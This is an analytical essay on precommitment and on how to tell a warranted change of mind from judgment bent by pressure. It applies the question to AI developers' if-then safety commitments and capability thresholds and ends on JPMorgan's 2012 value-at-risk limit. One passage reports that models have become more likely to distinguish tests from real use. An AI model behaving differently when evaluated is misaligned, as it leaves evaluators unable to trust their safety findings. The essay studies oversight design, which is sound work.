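# Telling compromised judgment from a warranted change of mind when a commitment comes due

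## Precommitment and the two ways of getting a reversal wrong

Precommitment means acting now to restrict or penalise one's own later choices. People and organisations precommit when they expect temptation, fear or commercial pressure to impair their judgment later. The usual illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths, and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The usual objection is that precommitment can also block a warranted change of mind, as the ropes would if the ship caught fire and Ulysses needed to escape.

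A precommitment that guards against compromised judgment can also block a warranted change of mind. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) began *The intimate contest for self-command* with the lines in which Ulysses is told that the crew must tie him with more rope if he begs to be set free. The crew must therefore treat any plea for release as an effect of the Sirens' song. This protects him from the Sirens, but it would kill him if the ship caught fire, because the crew have wax in their ears and could not hear him shout a warning. If they guessed that he wanted to be freed, they would add more rope. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) writes in *Ulysses Unbound* that he often asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

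A reversal here means a later decision not to do what the commitment requires, because the decider now thinks it is unnecessary or wrong. Some reversals rest on warranted updating, a change of belief that the evidence supports regardless of what the decider wants to be true. Others come from a judgment shift, in which the temptation or pressure that the commitment was meant to resist has changed what the decider thinks is best. The decider often cannot tell which has happened.

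### Why bind a later self who knows more

It seems that the later self should decide, because it has all the earlier information and whatever has come in since. The social theorist Jon Elster concedes as much at the start of *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), where he says that in most of everyday life people would rather have more options than fewer. His exceptions are people who want to protect themselves against passion, a change in their own preferences, or time-inconsistency. They do this by removing an option, making it harder or slower to reach, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists.

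Time-inconsistency matters most here, because it produces a reversal without new information. People value a reward more as it comes nearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how this can reverse a preference between a small early reward and a larger later one. The person prefers the larger reward when both are far off, but comes to prefer the smaller one as it gets close. Someone may plan for years to save for retirement and still spend each contribution when it falls due, without having learned anything new about retirement.

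In a later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) separated such cases from ordinary changes of mood. A person planning dinner after breakfast wants to choose what they will feel like eating that evening. A hotel guest who asks for a room without a television, knowing that the late movie will be tempting, wants to avoid acting on the evening's preference. In Schelling's main example, from an early film of *Moby Dick*, three seamen hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron, though Ahab begs them to stop. He is lucid, knows what an untreated wound will do, and probably understands the stakes better than anyone watching. Schelling assumes that nobody doubts the sailors did what they had to do. If so, knowing more does not by itself entitle the later self to make the decision.

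But Schelling came to doubt that the case was easy. He had supposed that in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, then wondered what that proved, since he wasn't facing the iron when he said it. The earlier essay has a milder version of the same worry. As a boy, Schelling admired the polar explorer Admiral Byrd and resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision every evening while he was warm and cursed himself for it every night when he was cold. The self who makes the commitment has a distorted view too, since it is easy to be resolute about discomfort that is still some way off.

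Neither the self who makes a commitment nor the later self who wants to reverse it is reliable by default. Making a commitment impossible to reverse is worthwhile when the expected harm from bad reversals is greater than the expected harm from blocking good ones. This is easy to judge for Ulysses because the Sirens' song is certain and fatal, the danger lasts only for a short stretch of sea, and a good reason to untie him, such as a fire on the ship, is unlikely to arise. The odds are less clear for most other commitments.

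### The two errors

A person can wrongly abandon a commitment or wrongly keep it. Schelling's discussion of smoking shows how ordinary the second error would be. Suppose the law let people arrange to pay a forfeit whenever an informer caught them with a cigarette. A man who has signed up then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, or somebody develops a harmless tobacco, or new research establishes that he is not susceptible to the hazard. Each is a good reason to stop enforcing the rule. Schelling asks whether anyone can design a way out of a commitment that was built to have none, and adds that people must not be able to abuse it to undo the commitment's benefits.

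No rule can prevent both wrongful releases and wrongful refusals to release unless the evidence perfectly separates good reversals from bad ones. Whoever enforces the commitment has to act on what they can observe, which for Ulysses's crew means what he says, the reasons he gives, and the state of the ship. Suppose he mouths "fire" with no smoke in sight, and he might do this either because the hold is burning or because he wants to get to the Sirens. A rule that never releases him wrongly must keep him tied every time he does this, including when the hold is burning, while a rule that never holds him wrongly must free him every time, including when he has invented the fire. Smoke that the crew can see for themselves would help, because the Sirens' song does not produce smoke. Better evidence of this kind reduces the number of ambiguous cases, but somebody still has to choose which mistake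 to risk more often in those that remain.

Schelling reaches the same conclusion from a much graver example, a patient who pleads at night to die and by day to live. A bystander who does not know which plea to credit has to weigh how likely and how serious a mistake would be on each side. For contracts of self-restraint, Schelling proposes a partial remedy. If a man has asked to be locked in a cell until he sobers up and then screams for release, somebody should find out why, but the contract stands if he only wants cigarettes or heroin.

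That works well when the bad reasons sound different from the good ones, but not when the later self argues, as Schelling also imagines, that the earlier self could not have known what the later one knows now. Every later self can truthfully say this, whether tempted or not, so an inspector learns very little from hearing it.

Unlike Ulysses, an organisation can appoint a permanent enforcer to hold it to its commitments. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) opens with a comparison by the philosopher Spinoza. Ulysses' crew obeyed him by refusing his later orders, and kings imitate him when they instruct their judges to apply established law even against the king. The analogy is imperfect, because the people who write an organisation's rule may not be the people it later restrains. It also depends on there being a judge. Schelling points out that the law enforces promises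 to other people but not promises to oneself, on the reasoning that whoever receives a promise can always release the person who made it. He calls an unenforceable promise to oneself a vow. A company that announces a limit on its own conduct but keeps the power to amend it has made something close to a vow.

### If-then commitments at AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models have made commitments of this sort since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to give a malicious novice advice that creates a substantial chance of their producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical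 or biological weapon. Y requires that a determined user reliably fail to get such advice from the model. It also requires that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the stored numbers that make it work, since anyone who has the weights can remove its trained refusals. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once there are signs that a model is close to having capability X.

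A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the "then." A frontier safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out its thresholds, tests and promised responses. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model above the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one above the "Critical" threshold needs them while still in development.

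It is hard to tell whether a model is over a threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group, but nobody can run it. Developers mostly use tasks that are easier than the dangerous one, such as answering questions about biology. If a model fails an easy test, the developer can argue that it would fail the hard one. If the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but still doesn't know whether the model would pass the hard one. Some commitments therefore include a buffer and take effect when the threshold looks near.

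Several companies were in roughly this position in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers that released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which resembles the choice between the two errors. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

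The decision rests with the developer. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision on release, and can accept any remaining risk, after hearing from an internal safety advisory group. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to what its framework calls the appropriate governance function. California's Senate Bill 53 adds some outside pressure to comply by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes part of the vow an obligation to somebody else. But the developer still writes the thresholds, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison allow for revisions.

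The commitment also comes due at about the worst moment for clear judgment. An if-then commitment requires little until a model gets close to the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment primer lists this as an advantage, because people who doubt that the danger will ever arise can sign up expecting to pay for little more than testing. The other demands then arrive all at once. By that point the developer has paid for the training, has a model that may be better than anything it sells, and needs a favourable finding to release it. Bengio and colleagues put developers' announced investment in data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars, which has to be earned back. They also note that most risk management remains voluntary, so a company that stops cannot count on its rivals to stop. Its executives may conclude that a pause would hand the market to a competitor with a similar model and make nobody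 safer. Sometimes they will be right, but one would also expect people to reach that conclusion when a launch is close and the harm is distant and uncertain, which are the conditions under which preferences reverse.

### What "safe after all" can mean

A developer that has treated a model as at or over a threshold and then decides the model is safe may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can give no support to another.

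It may mean that the model is below the threshold. That is a claim about ability, and it implies that the earlier alarm was false. A false alarm can occur when a model does well on a test because it memorised similar problems in training, but then fails on fresh ones. Testers can also miss a dangerous ability that appears only when somebody prompts the model differently or gives it better tools, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

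The developer may also accept that the model has the ability but argue that the safeguards suffice. This need not be a reversal, because the framework called for safeguards and the developer has supplied them. It becomes one if the developer relaxes the standard for sufficient safeguards, and the framework's wording often leaves room for that. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, a model is acceptable if mitigations have brought the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". An outsider could not easily show that a decision had breached that standard.

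A developer that has stopped may claim that it is safe to resume. Under version 2.2 of its framework, which Anthropic replaced in 2026, the company had to take a model out of service if it lacked the required safeguards and even interim measures could not match them. The model could return once it met the standard. To justify resuming, a developer needs evidence that something missing when it stopped is now present, and impatience with the stop does not count.

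The remaining claim is that the rule was wrong, either because the threshold was in the wrong place or because it described a danger that does not exist. Meta's framework includes a procedure that can lead to this conclusion. If a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario uniquely possible, Meta pauses development, reduces the risk as far as it can, and investigates whether other barriers to the catastrophe remain. If they do, it adds new scenarios to the framework and scores the model again. A model could therefore drop below the threshold because the description of the danger changed, even though the model's capabilities did not. That might be the right result, since a model that can guide every laboratory step is less dangerous if the weapon also needs a material that no one can obtain. But a company that had already decided to continue could use the same steps to justify its decision.

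A developer that accepts any of these claims when the model is dangerous has made a false clearance. One that rejects a true claim needlessly withholds a useful model. Three tests might help tell the cases apart. The decider can state in advance which reasons would justify a reversal, as Ulysses could have told his crew to cut him loose for smoke or a leak. The commitment can include an evidence threshold, which sets how strong the evidence for a reversal must be. Raising it reduces false clearances but increases needless withholding. Or someone with no stake in the outcome can carry out an independent review, as Schelling wanted somebody to go to the cell and find out what the prisoner was screaming about.

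## Why the decider cannot tell from the inside

People can abandon a resolution out of weakness without feeling that they are giving in, because by then their judgment may have changed too. Richard Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution, which is an intention formed partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later, with no external constraint to enforce it. The traditional philosophical account instead equates weakness of will with akrasia, which is knowingly acting against one's own judgment about what is best. If that account were right, people could detect weakness by checking whether they were acting against their judgment. Holton separates the two with an example. A man who thinks he ought to give up meat but has never intended to is akratic but not weak-willed, while a man who keeps vowing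 to give it up and keeps eating steak is weak-willed.

### How temptation changes beliefs

According to Holton, desire sometimes overwhelms a person's judgment, but it can also corrupt that judgment, so that people do what they now think best although they would not have thought it best "in a cooler moment". For example, someone who has resolved not to drink with dinner, and could easily hold out, has the wine anyway and often decides at the same time that there was no good reason to refuse it. After such a shift, they see nothing to confess because, as far as they can tell, they considered the matter and changed their mind.

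Holton proposed a mechanism in a later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), and Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) describes that mechanism before criticising it. People who foresee that they are about to give in and smoke a cigarette find it uncomfortable to believe that it would be better not to. The easiest way to end the discomfort is to drop that belief, which leaves them with a coherent story about their own conduct that they believe.

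The evidence that discomfort causes the shift in judgment is thinner than the evidence for the shift itself. Holton relies on a study by the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller (1983), in which children waited for a preferred reward but could end the wait and take a lesser one. The children came to value the preferred reward less. Metapsychology's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* points out that their preferences did not fully reverse, so Holton has to assume that the rest of the shift happens by the time people succumb. Luca Ferrero's (2012) review of the book accepts that the studies support a shift in judgment but notes that the explanation that discomfort causes it is Holton's own. Temptation might shift judgment just by holding a person's attention on the attractive option. A detail in Holton's earlier paper may matter more in practice. Thinking about the benefits of holding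 out weakened resolve only when the two rewards were of broadly similar value. When the reward for waiting was much larger, thinking about it seemed to help. If adults behave the same way, judgment is least stable when the options are close in value, which is when people most need it.

People can also break a commitment without changing their minds about it. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler (2024) describes a morning when he has decided to finish part of a paper before teaching at noon. He answers emails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter for inspiration and reformats his bibliography, and by noon he has added only a paragraph and a footnote. He never revoked the decision. Each delay seemed compatible with it, because "getting the writing done" leaves open whether a coffee break counts as part of writing. Prohibitions can fail in the same way, as when a parent who has sworn off yelling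 insists that he is only raising his voice. Schwenkler observes that people who give in often believe they are being quite reasonable. In these cases, they don't notice any reversal they could examine.

### Holton's two tiers

If temptation alters a person's judgment, they cannot rely on that judgment to resist it. Holton's solution in his book is to make a resolution, which consists of two intentions, one to do something and another not to reconsider doing it. A smoker who has resolved to quit intends not to smoke and also intends not to reconsider when somebody offers a cigarette.

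Holton distinguishes revising a resolution, which means changing it, from reconsidering it, which means suspending it while one thinks. A person can in principle reconsider and then carry on as before, but Holton says that in practice suspending a resolution can be like taking the bolts out of a sluice gate to feel the force of the water. A smoker can still rehearse the resolution, reminding himself of it and the reasons for it without putting it in doubt. Some children did this in Walter Mischel's experiments on delayed reward, where a child could ring a bell and get one cookie at once, or wait for an adult and get two. Children waited less well when they could see the cookies, whether the one or the two. Successful children murmured that they were waiting for two cookies, covered their eyes, sang, or in one case took a nap.

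Holton's lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), use a naval example to argue that it can be rational to stick to a plan that one would drop on reflection. A ship's instruments show an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain could wait to calculate the exact position and then fire one missile, but he expects further attacks that will need his attention, so he plans to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the time comes. If he reconsidered at that moment, he might well do better with a single missile, but it is still sensible for him to plan not to reconsider. Holton concludes that it is irrational to reconsider, decide that one ought to revise, and then refuse to, but it need not be irrational to avoid reconsidering, even if doing so would have led to revision.

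Never reconsidering would be absurd, so Holton offers provisional rules of thumb. It is reasonable to tend not to reconsider a resolution when facing the temptation it was meant to defeat, or when one's judgment will be worse than when one made it. It is reasonable to tend to reconsider if the reasons for the resolution no longer hold, if circumstances differ in important ways from what one expected, or if the original reasoning contained an important mistake. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it is like, and becomes desperately thirsty after one, should drink. Holton calls persisting in such a case stubbornness.

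The rules for reconsidering a commitment and the rules against it can apply at once. Suppose a developer has committed to withhold a model that crosses a capability threshold, the launch is a month away, and a new test suggests that the threshold was badly drawn. The developer faces the pressure it foresaw when it made the commitment, but it also has grounds for thinking that its original reasoning was mistaken. Holton admits this conflict, noting that people whose judgment has shifted will usually believe that one of the rules for reconsidering applies, and will often be right, since circumstances do change. He advises people to learn from experience which rules to favour, and those prone to self-deception to lean towards not reconsidering. But people can follow this advice only if they know how prone they are to self-deception, which self-deceivers are badly placed to judge.

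Holton's remedy also suits a smoker better than it suits an AI developer. A smoker who has resolved to quit can keep the resolution for years without reconsidering the case for smoking. A developer can refuse to reconsider where the threshold in an if-then commitment should be, but to apply the commitment it must still judge whether a model has reached that threshold. It therefore has to examine the evidence at the moment when Holton would advise it not to think.

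Some of the psychology Holton relied on has not held up well. In 2003 Holton treated willpower as something like a muscle, citing experiments on "ego depletion" in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolate gave up sooner on puzzles. Holton warned that this research was not yet secure. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) later repeated a depletion experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Their result weakens the claim that willpower runs out with use, but the two-tier account requires only that people can sometimes leave a question closed, and that they do better for it.

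### Liberman's objection

Liberman argues that temptation undermines the second intention, not to reconsider, in the same way as the first. Suppose a woman has resolved not to eat doughnuts and also intends not to reconsider that resolution. When she sees a doughnut, temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to eat it. To make sense of her own behaviour, she has to eat it on purpose, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to intend to eat it. She cannot sensibly intend both to eat it and not to, so she seems to have just as strong a reason to give up her intention not to eat it, and therefore to reconsider it. Reconsidering would go against her second intention, so she seems to have the same reason to drop that intention too.

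The argument depends on the principle that if there seems to be a reason for some end, there seems to be an equally strong reason for the only sensible means to it. For example, someone in Los Angeles with a good reason to spend a long weekend in New York has an equally good reason to buy the plane ticket. A third intention, not to reconsider the second, would fail in the same way. Liberman claims only that a second intention is not a reliable reason why resolutions work, not that they never work.

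Liberman's own proposal replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People routinely and rationally act against their desires, as when they file their taxes, so the woman could reconsider without getting rid of the desire, and the chain would break. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, turns the objection back on her. Temptation typically takes the form of a desire that swamps other desires, so it is hard to see why the desire not to reconsider should survive. Liberman says that this desire has separate support, because people want to be effective agents who carry out their plans. Bruxvoort replies that someone training for a race who follows the schedule through an injury is not being effective, and that such considerations may not count for much in the moment of temptation anyway.

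*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers the best reply to Liberman. It proposes that a person can rationally stay resolute by attending to disagreement with their own past judgments. Most people would become less sure of a conclusion if an equally well-informed colleague looked at the same evidence and reached the opposite one. An earlier self who thought carefully about smoking and decided against it is like that colleague. The disagreement gives the person a reason to doubt their present judgment, apart from any argument for or against smoking. This is roughly what Liberman said was missing, a reason not to reconsider that doesn't just repeat the case for the original intention.

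The reply works only while the tempted person still treats the earlier self as an equal. Someone undergoing judgment shift can accept that the two selves disagree but say that the earlier one was overcautious or had not seen the new results, and sometimes they will be right. So the reply gives people a good reason to distrust a reversal but no way to tell which reversals deserve distrust.

### Whether to defer to a later self

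Probability theory gives a more exact way to put the question of trust. Let P₀ stand for a person's credences now, meaning their degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P₁ stand for their credences at some later time. The Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Belief and the Will* (1984), holds that for any claim A and any number r,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

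If I suppose that I will later be 90% confident of something, I should be 90% confident of it now. This is sensible if my later self will know everything I know now and more. But the principle also implies that nobody could rationally tie themselves to a mast because they expected to form a false belief, since they would have to start believing now whatever they expected to believe later.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument. Suppose I now think that if I become 90% confident after a party that I could drive home safely, there is only a 20% chance that I could. A bookmaker who knows this can buy a bet from me now for 20 pence that pays him £1 if I could drive safely, and is called off if I don't become 90% confident. If I do become that confident, he sells me the same bet for 90 pence. The two bets cancel out, and I have lost 70 pence whether or not I was fit to drive.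 With a small side bet, he can also guarantee himself a profit if I don't become 90% confident.

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen replied that a bookmaker could do the same to a married couple who disagreed, by buying bets from one and selling them to the other. Nobody thinks this makes it irrational for them to disagree. Christensen also imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it should not conclude now that they will be able to fly, though the Reflection Principle requires this. The principle fails whenever someone has reason to expect that their later belief will not be a sound response to evidence.

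R. A. Briggs made the limit precise in *Distorted Reflection* (2009). The principle holds for people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence and who know their own present credences. Everyone else needs to correct for the distortion they expect. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) treats van Fraassen's version as a principle about learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting and other unfavourable changes. For example, if I have only become tired and forgotten things since Monday, then on Friday I should defer to what I thought on Monday.

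To apply either principle, a person must know whether the change was favourable. Beforehand, they can at least estimate the chance that it will be unfavourable. Afterwards, if their judgment has shifted, they will sincerely report having learned something, and so will pick the principle that favours their later self.

### How distrust becomes dogmatism

Ignoring the later self altogether might seem safer, but it would license a closed mind about everything a person takes themselves to know. Saul Kripke showed this in a 1972 lecture, eventually published as *On Two Paradoxes of Knowledge* (2011). Suppose I know that a claim is true. Then any evidence against it is misleading, because it points away from the truth. I don't want to be misled, so I should resolve now to disregard any such evidence I come across in future. Each step looks acceptable, and the same reasoning applies to any other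 claim I take myself to know.

The usual answer, which Gilbert Harman gave in *Thought* (1973), is that new evidence can destroy knowledge as well as oppose it. I may know today that the shop opens at nine, but once I see a notice on the door giving the time as ten, I no longer know it, so I have lost my justification for ignoring the notice.

Harman's answer works less well against a version of the paradox for people who distrust themselves. A developer might reason that commercial pressure will compromise its judgment near a launch, that any argument for release it then finds persuasive will be a product of that pressure, and that it should therefore disregard all such arguments. A good argument that the model is safe doesn't undermine the premise about pressure. If anything, the developer will take the argument's persuasiveness as further proof that its judgment is compromised, just as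 Ulysses' crew would take his pleas to be untied as proof that the Sirens' song had affected him.

Even if many of these arguments will be rationalizations, this one may not be. Distrust should reduce the weight of a later judgment, but seldom to nothing. In the notation above, if the later credence carried no information about A, then P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) would equal P₀(A), and the person should keep their original credence. If the later credence were wholly trustworthy, the conditional probability would equal r. For a decider who is under pressure but still looking at real evidence, the right value usually lies between the two. Uneven distrust also creates bias, since a developer that discounts every reassuring result and accepts every alarming one at face value will drift towards thinking its models dangerous, whether or not they are.

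### What experiments show about self-serving judgment

The philosophical argument leaves open how often pressure distorts an honest reading of evidence, and by how much. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* by giving pairs of students the materials from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small prize for accuracy. The pair then tried to settle, with legal costs rising the longer they took. If they failed, the judge's award applied.

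Some pairs of students learned their roles before reading the case, and others learned them afterwards. Among pairs who learned their roles first, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who read the case first, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. Everyone knew their role by the time they guessed and stood to gain from guessing accurately. Most of the gap therefore came from how the students had read the evidence, and they could not have corrected it by resolving to be honest when they wrote down their guesses.

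Telling people about the bias did not help much either. Babcock and Loewenstein report in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that students who read about it got better at predicting the other side's estimate but did not change their own. Making students list the weaknesses in their own case worked far better, cutting failures to settle from 35% to 4%. It seems people can reduce the distortion from the inside, at least in a simple problem like this one, but they have to look for specific weaknesses in their own position rather than just intend to be fair.

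Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues (2020) used the same idea about timing in *Bribing the Self*. Participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose, and earned a commission for recommending one of them. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others afterwards but before they gave their advice. Advice was more biased when people knew about the commission from the start, although a cynical adviser would take the commission in either case. People who knew early could persuade themselves that the option with the commission was better. To earn the commission, those who had already formed a view had to recommend an investment they had just judged to be worse, and they were less willing to do so.

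In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, a set of experiments with more than 9,000 participants, Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia (2023) let advisers choose the order in which they received information. About 30% preferred to see the evidence first, which made it harder to distort their beliefs, while more than 40% preferred the order that made it easier, even when the choice cost nothing. The researchers then randomly decided whether advisers got the order they had chosen. Seeing the evidence first reduced self-serving advice only among advisers who had chosen that order, and the other order enabled such advice only among those who had preferred it. This complicates the lesson of the earlier experiments, because it suggests that an organisation gains less from imposing a safeguard on reluctant people than from having people who want one.

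People are also poor at detecting their own bias even when somebody points it out. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked students to rate themselves against their peers, and most of those in the relevant group rated themselves above average. The researchers then told them that people tend to overrate themselves and asked whether their ratings had been accurate. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said they had been objective and 13% said they had been too modest. Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their conduct but themselves by introspection. They look for a motive to distort, find none, and conclude that they are unbiased, but someone whose judgment has shifted will find none either.

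It is harder to say how far these findings apply to experts, because most participants were students or online volunteers working on an unfamiliar problem for small sums. Intelligence offers little protection, since Richard West and colleagues (2012) found that the blind spot was no smaller in people who did better on reasoning tests. Professionals with real stakes can show similar distortions. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang (1996) asked union and school-board presidents in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to theirs for setting teacher pay. The districts the unions named paid about $700 a year more on average than those the boards named, although both sides knew the local market well.

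But training can help within its own field. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016) gave sitting judges problems of statutory interpretation designed to provoke their political sympathies. Judges with opposed outlooks largely agreed on the answers, while members of the public split along cultural lines. The same judges also split over the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, which suggests that legal training had not made them impartial in general. Judges have a settled method for reading statutes and a profession that criticises them when they depart from it. People who assess dangerous capabilities in AI models have a much newer method, and their employer has a commercial interest in the result. None of these experiments tested a committee of specialists deciding together over several weeks, who might catch one another's errors or might all want the same result. The experiments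 make a shift in such a group's judgment plausible, but they don't show how often it would happen.

### Whether the earlier self is the biased one

This may seem to favour the earlier self too much. The earlier self was further from the pressure, but it also knew less and was not especially good at seeing its own biases, as Schelling found with his blankets.

Carl Ginet's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* suggests where the earlier self's authority comes from and where it stops. Ginet compares an ordinary resolution with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Someone offers you a fortune if, on Monday, you intend to drink a toxin on Wednesday that will make you ill for a day. You get the money on Tuesday if you really did intend it, and you keep it whether or not you drink. On Monday you can already see that on Wednesday you will conclude, correctly, that you have no reason to drink.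 When you resolve to stop smoking, by contrast, you expect to change your mind but think, given your present values and beliefs, that the change will be what Ginet calls "a shift to error". It makes sense to guard against a change of mind that you foresee and already regard as a mistake.

That supports the earlier self only on matters it had considered. A smoker who resolved to quit anticipated cravings and can discount the arguments that come with them. But he did not anticipate the harmless tobacco in Schelling's example, so his resolution contains no judgment about it to defer to. Similarly, a developer's commitment may record a considered view about releasing a model that gives novices real help with a weapon, but no view about a model that passes the developer's test by a route nobody had thought of.

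The earlier self was also under pressure. A company may win credit with regulators or prospective staff by announcing a strict limit while none of its models is near it. This could lead it to promise more than it has thought through, or to choose wording that sounds strict but leaves room for the kind of drift that Schwenkler describes. The people who preferred to see their commission first in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments were making a choice about a future temptation, and many of them chose to leave themselves room to give in to it. A precommitment can therefore be biased too, including towards being easy to escape.

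Having the earlier self decide how much risk is acceptable and the later self decide what the facts are is not enough, because a person's stake in the outcome can also distort their view of the facts. In the bargaining experiments, the students who knew their roles first had the same values as the rest and read the same pages, but they differed over what the judge had awarded. The later self has more evidence but is worse placed to interpret it than the earlier self was. Someone can partly address this by deciding in advance how to interpret possible results, but only for the results they foresee.

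The earlier self was further from the pressure, which is a reason to take its judgment seriously on the evidence it had, but not to prefer its judgment on evidence it had never seen. A developer that cites a new result in favour of release has not yet shown that its judgment is sound, but it has made a claim that other people can check. If it has nothing new to cite and has only come to see the old results differently as the launch approached, it is in the same position as the students who learned their roles first.

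## Establishing what has changed since the commitment

Judging a reversal starts with listing what has changed since the decider made the commitment. Each entry needs a date, because something the decider already knew at the time cannot explain a later change of mind. Suppose a smoker quits, then at a party cites his grandfather, who smoked until he was ninety, as a reason to have a cigarette. He knew about his grandfather when he quit, so only the party is new. Holton's grounds for reconsidering, such as changed circumstances, suggest what might go on the list, but the decider still has to show that each entry is true.

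Each entry can be one of five kinds: a new fact about the hazard, a new way of measuring it, a new interpretation of the limit, a new view of the safeguards, or a new view of what others will do or of what one wants. An argument for reversal that mixes these kinds is hard to check, because when a critic shows that the new measurement is unsound, a defender may reply that the limit was too strict anyway. It helps to ask, for each entry, whether the decider would still reverse without it.

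### Five kinds of change

A new fact about the hazard shows that the danger has shrunk or was always smaller than people thought. For Schelling's smoker, this could be research establishing that he is not susceptible. The best record of such a fact is a dated observation that someone else can repeat and that would probably have come out differently if the danger were still there. A decider who is rationalizing can produce similar evidence by searching selectively. Someone who runs ten tests and reports only the two reassuring ones has still reported only true facts, so a reviewer needs a list of everything the decider tried, including abandoned tests.

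A new way of measuring can lower the reading while the hazard stays the same. A dieter who dislikes the number on the bathroom scales can buy new ones that read three kilos less. The old scales may have been wrong, and the dieter can find out by putting a known weight on both. A rationalizer chooses the new instrument for its reading and works out afterwards what was wrong with the old one. The record to ask for is therefore a set of paired readings, taken with both instruments on the same object at the same time, and an account of the old instrument's error that would make equal sense if the new reading had been higher.

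A new reading of the limit changes what counts as exceeding it, or where it is set. The parent in Schwenkler's example, who insists that he is only raising his voice, has adopted a new reading of "yelling". Evidence that a reading is honest comes from before the dispute: the wording, any notes on what the drafters feared, and how the decider applied the limit in earlier cases. The decider should also be willing to apply the new reading when it is inconvenient. The parent, for example, should accept that his teenage son isn't yelling either when he answers at the same volume.

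Someone with a new view of the safeguards accepts that the hazard is as large as ever but thinks that a safeguard now protects against it. They should be able to point to a safeguard that did not exist, or that nobody had tested, when the decider made the commitment, and to results from people who tried to defeat it. This kind of change is easy to imitate by counting a safeguard that is still only planned, or by rating an old one more highly without testing it again.

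A change in what a developer expects others to do can justify reversing a commitment, but it doesn't make the hazard any smaller. A developer that now expects its rivals to go ahead anyway has learned nothing about whether its own model is safe. The record should show what the rivals have done and whether the developer expected it when it made the commitment. If the developer already knew then that it had competitors, it cannot later cite their existence as a change.

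Changes in what a person wants leave no outside record. People are entitled to change their goals, and a smoker may sincerely come to care less about living to ninety, but the change counts for little if it happens just as someone offers them a cigarette. Because such a change is awkward to admit, people also have a motive to present it as one of the other kinds. AI developers may have the same motive when they rewrite their safety rules.

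### JPMorgan's value-at-risk limit

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits, went over a risk limit and got back under it by changing how it measured the risk. Its London traders also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee and a task force of the bank's own managers each reconstructed what happened.

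Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The 95% one-day VaR, which JPMorgan used for this limit, is the number v for which

P(L > v) = 0.05,

where L is the next day's loss. A VaR of $95 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in twenty, though it gives no idea how much more. A common way to estimate it is to take the market's movements on each of the past 200 days, say, work out what each would do to today's portfolio, and find the loss that only ten of the 200 exceed. If somebody calculates those movements as half their true size, the estimated losses will be roughly half their true size too.

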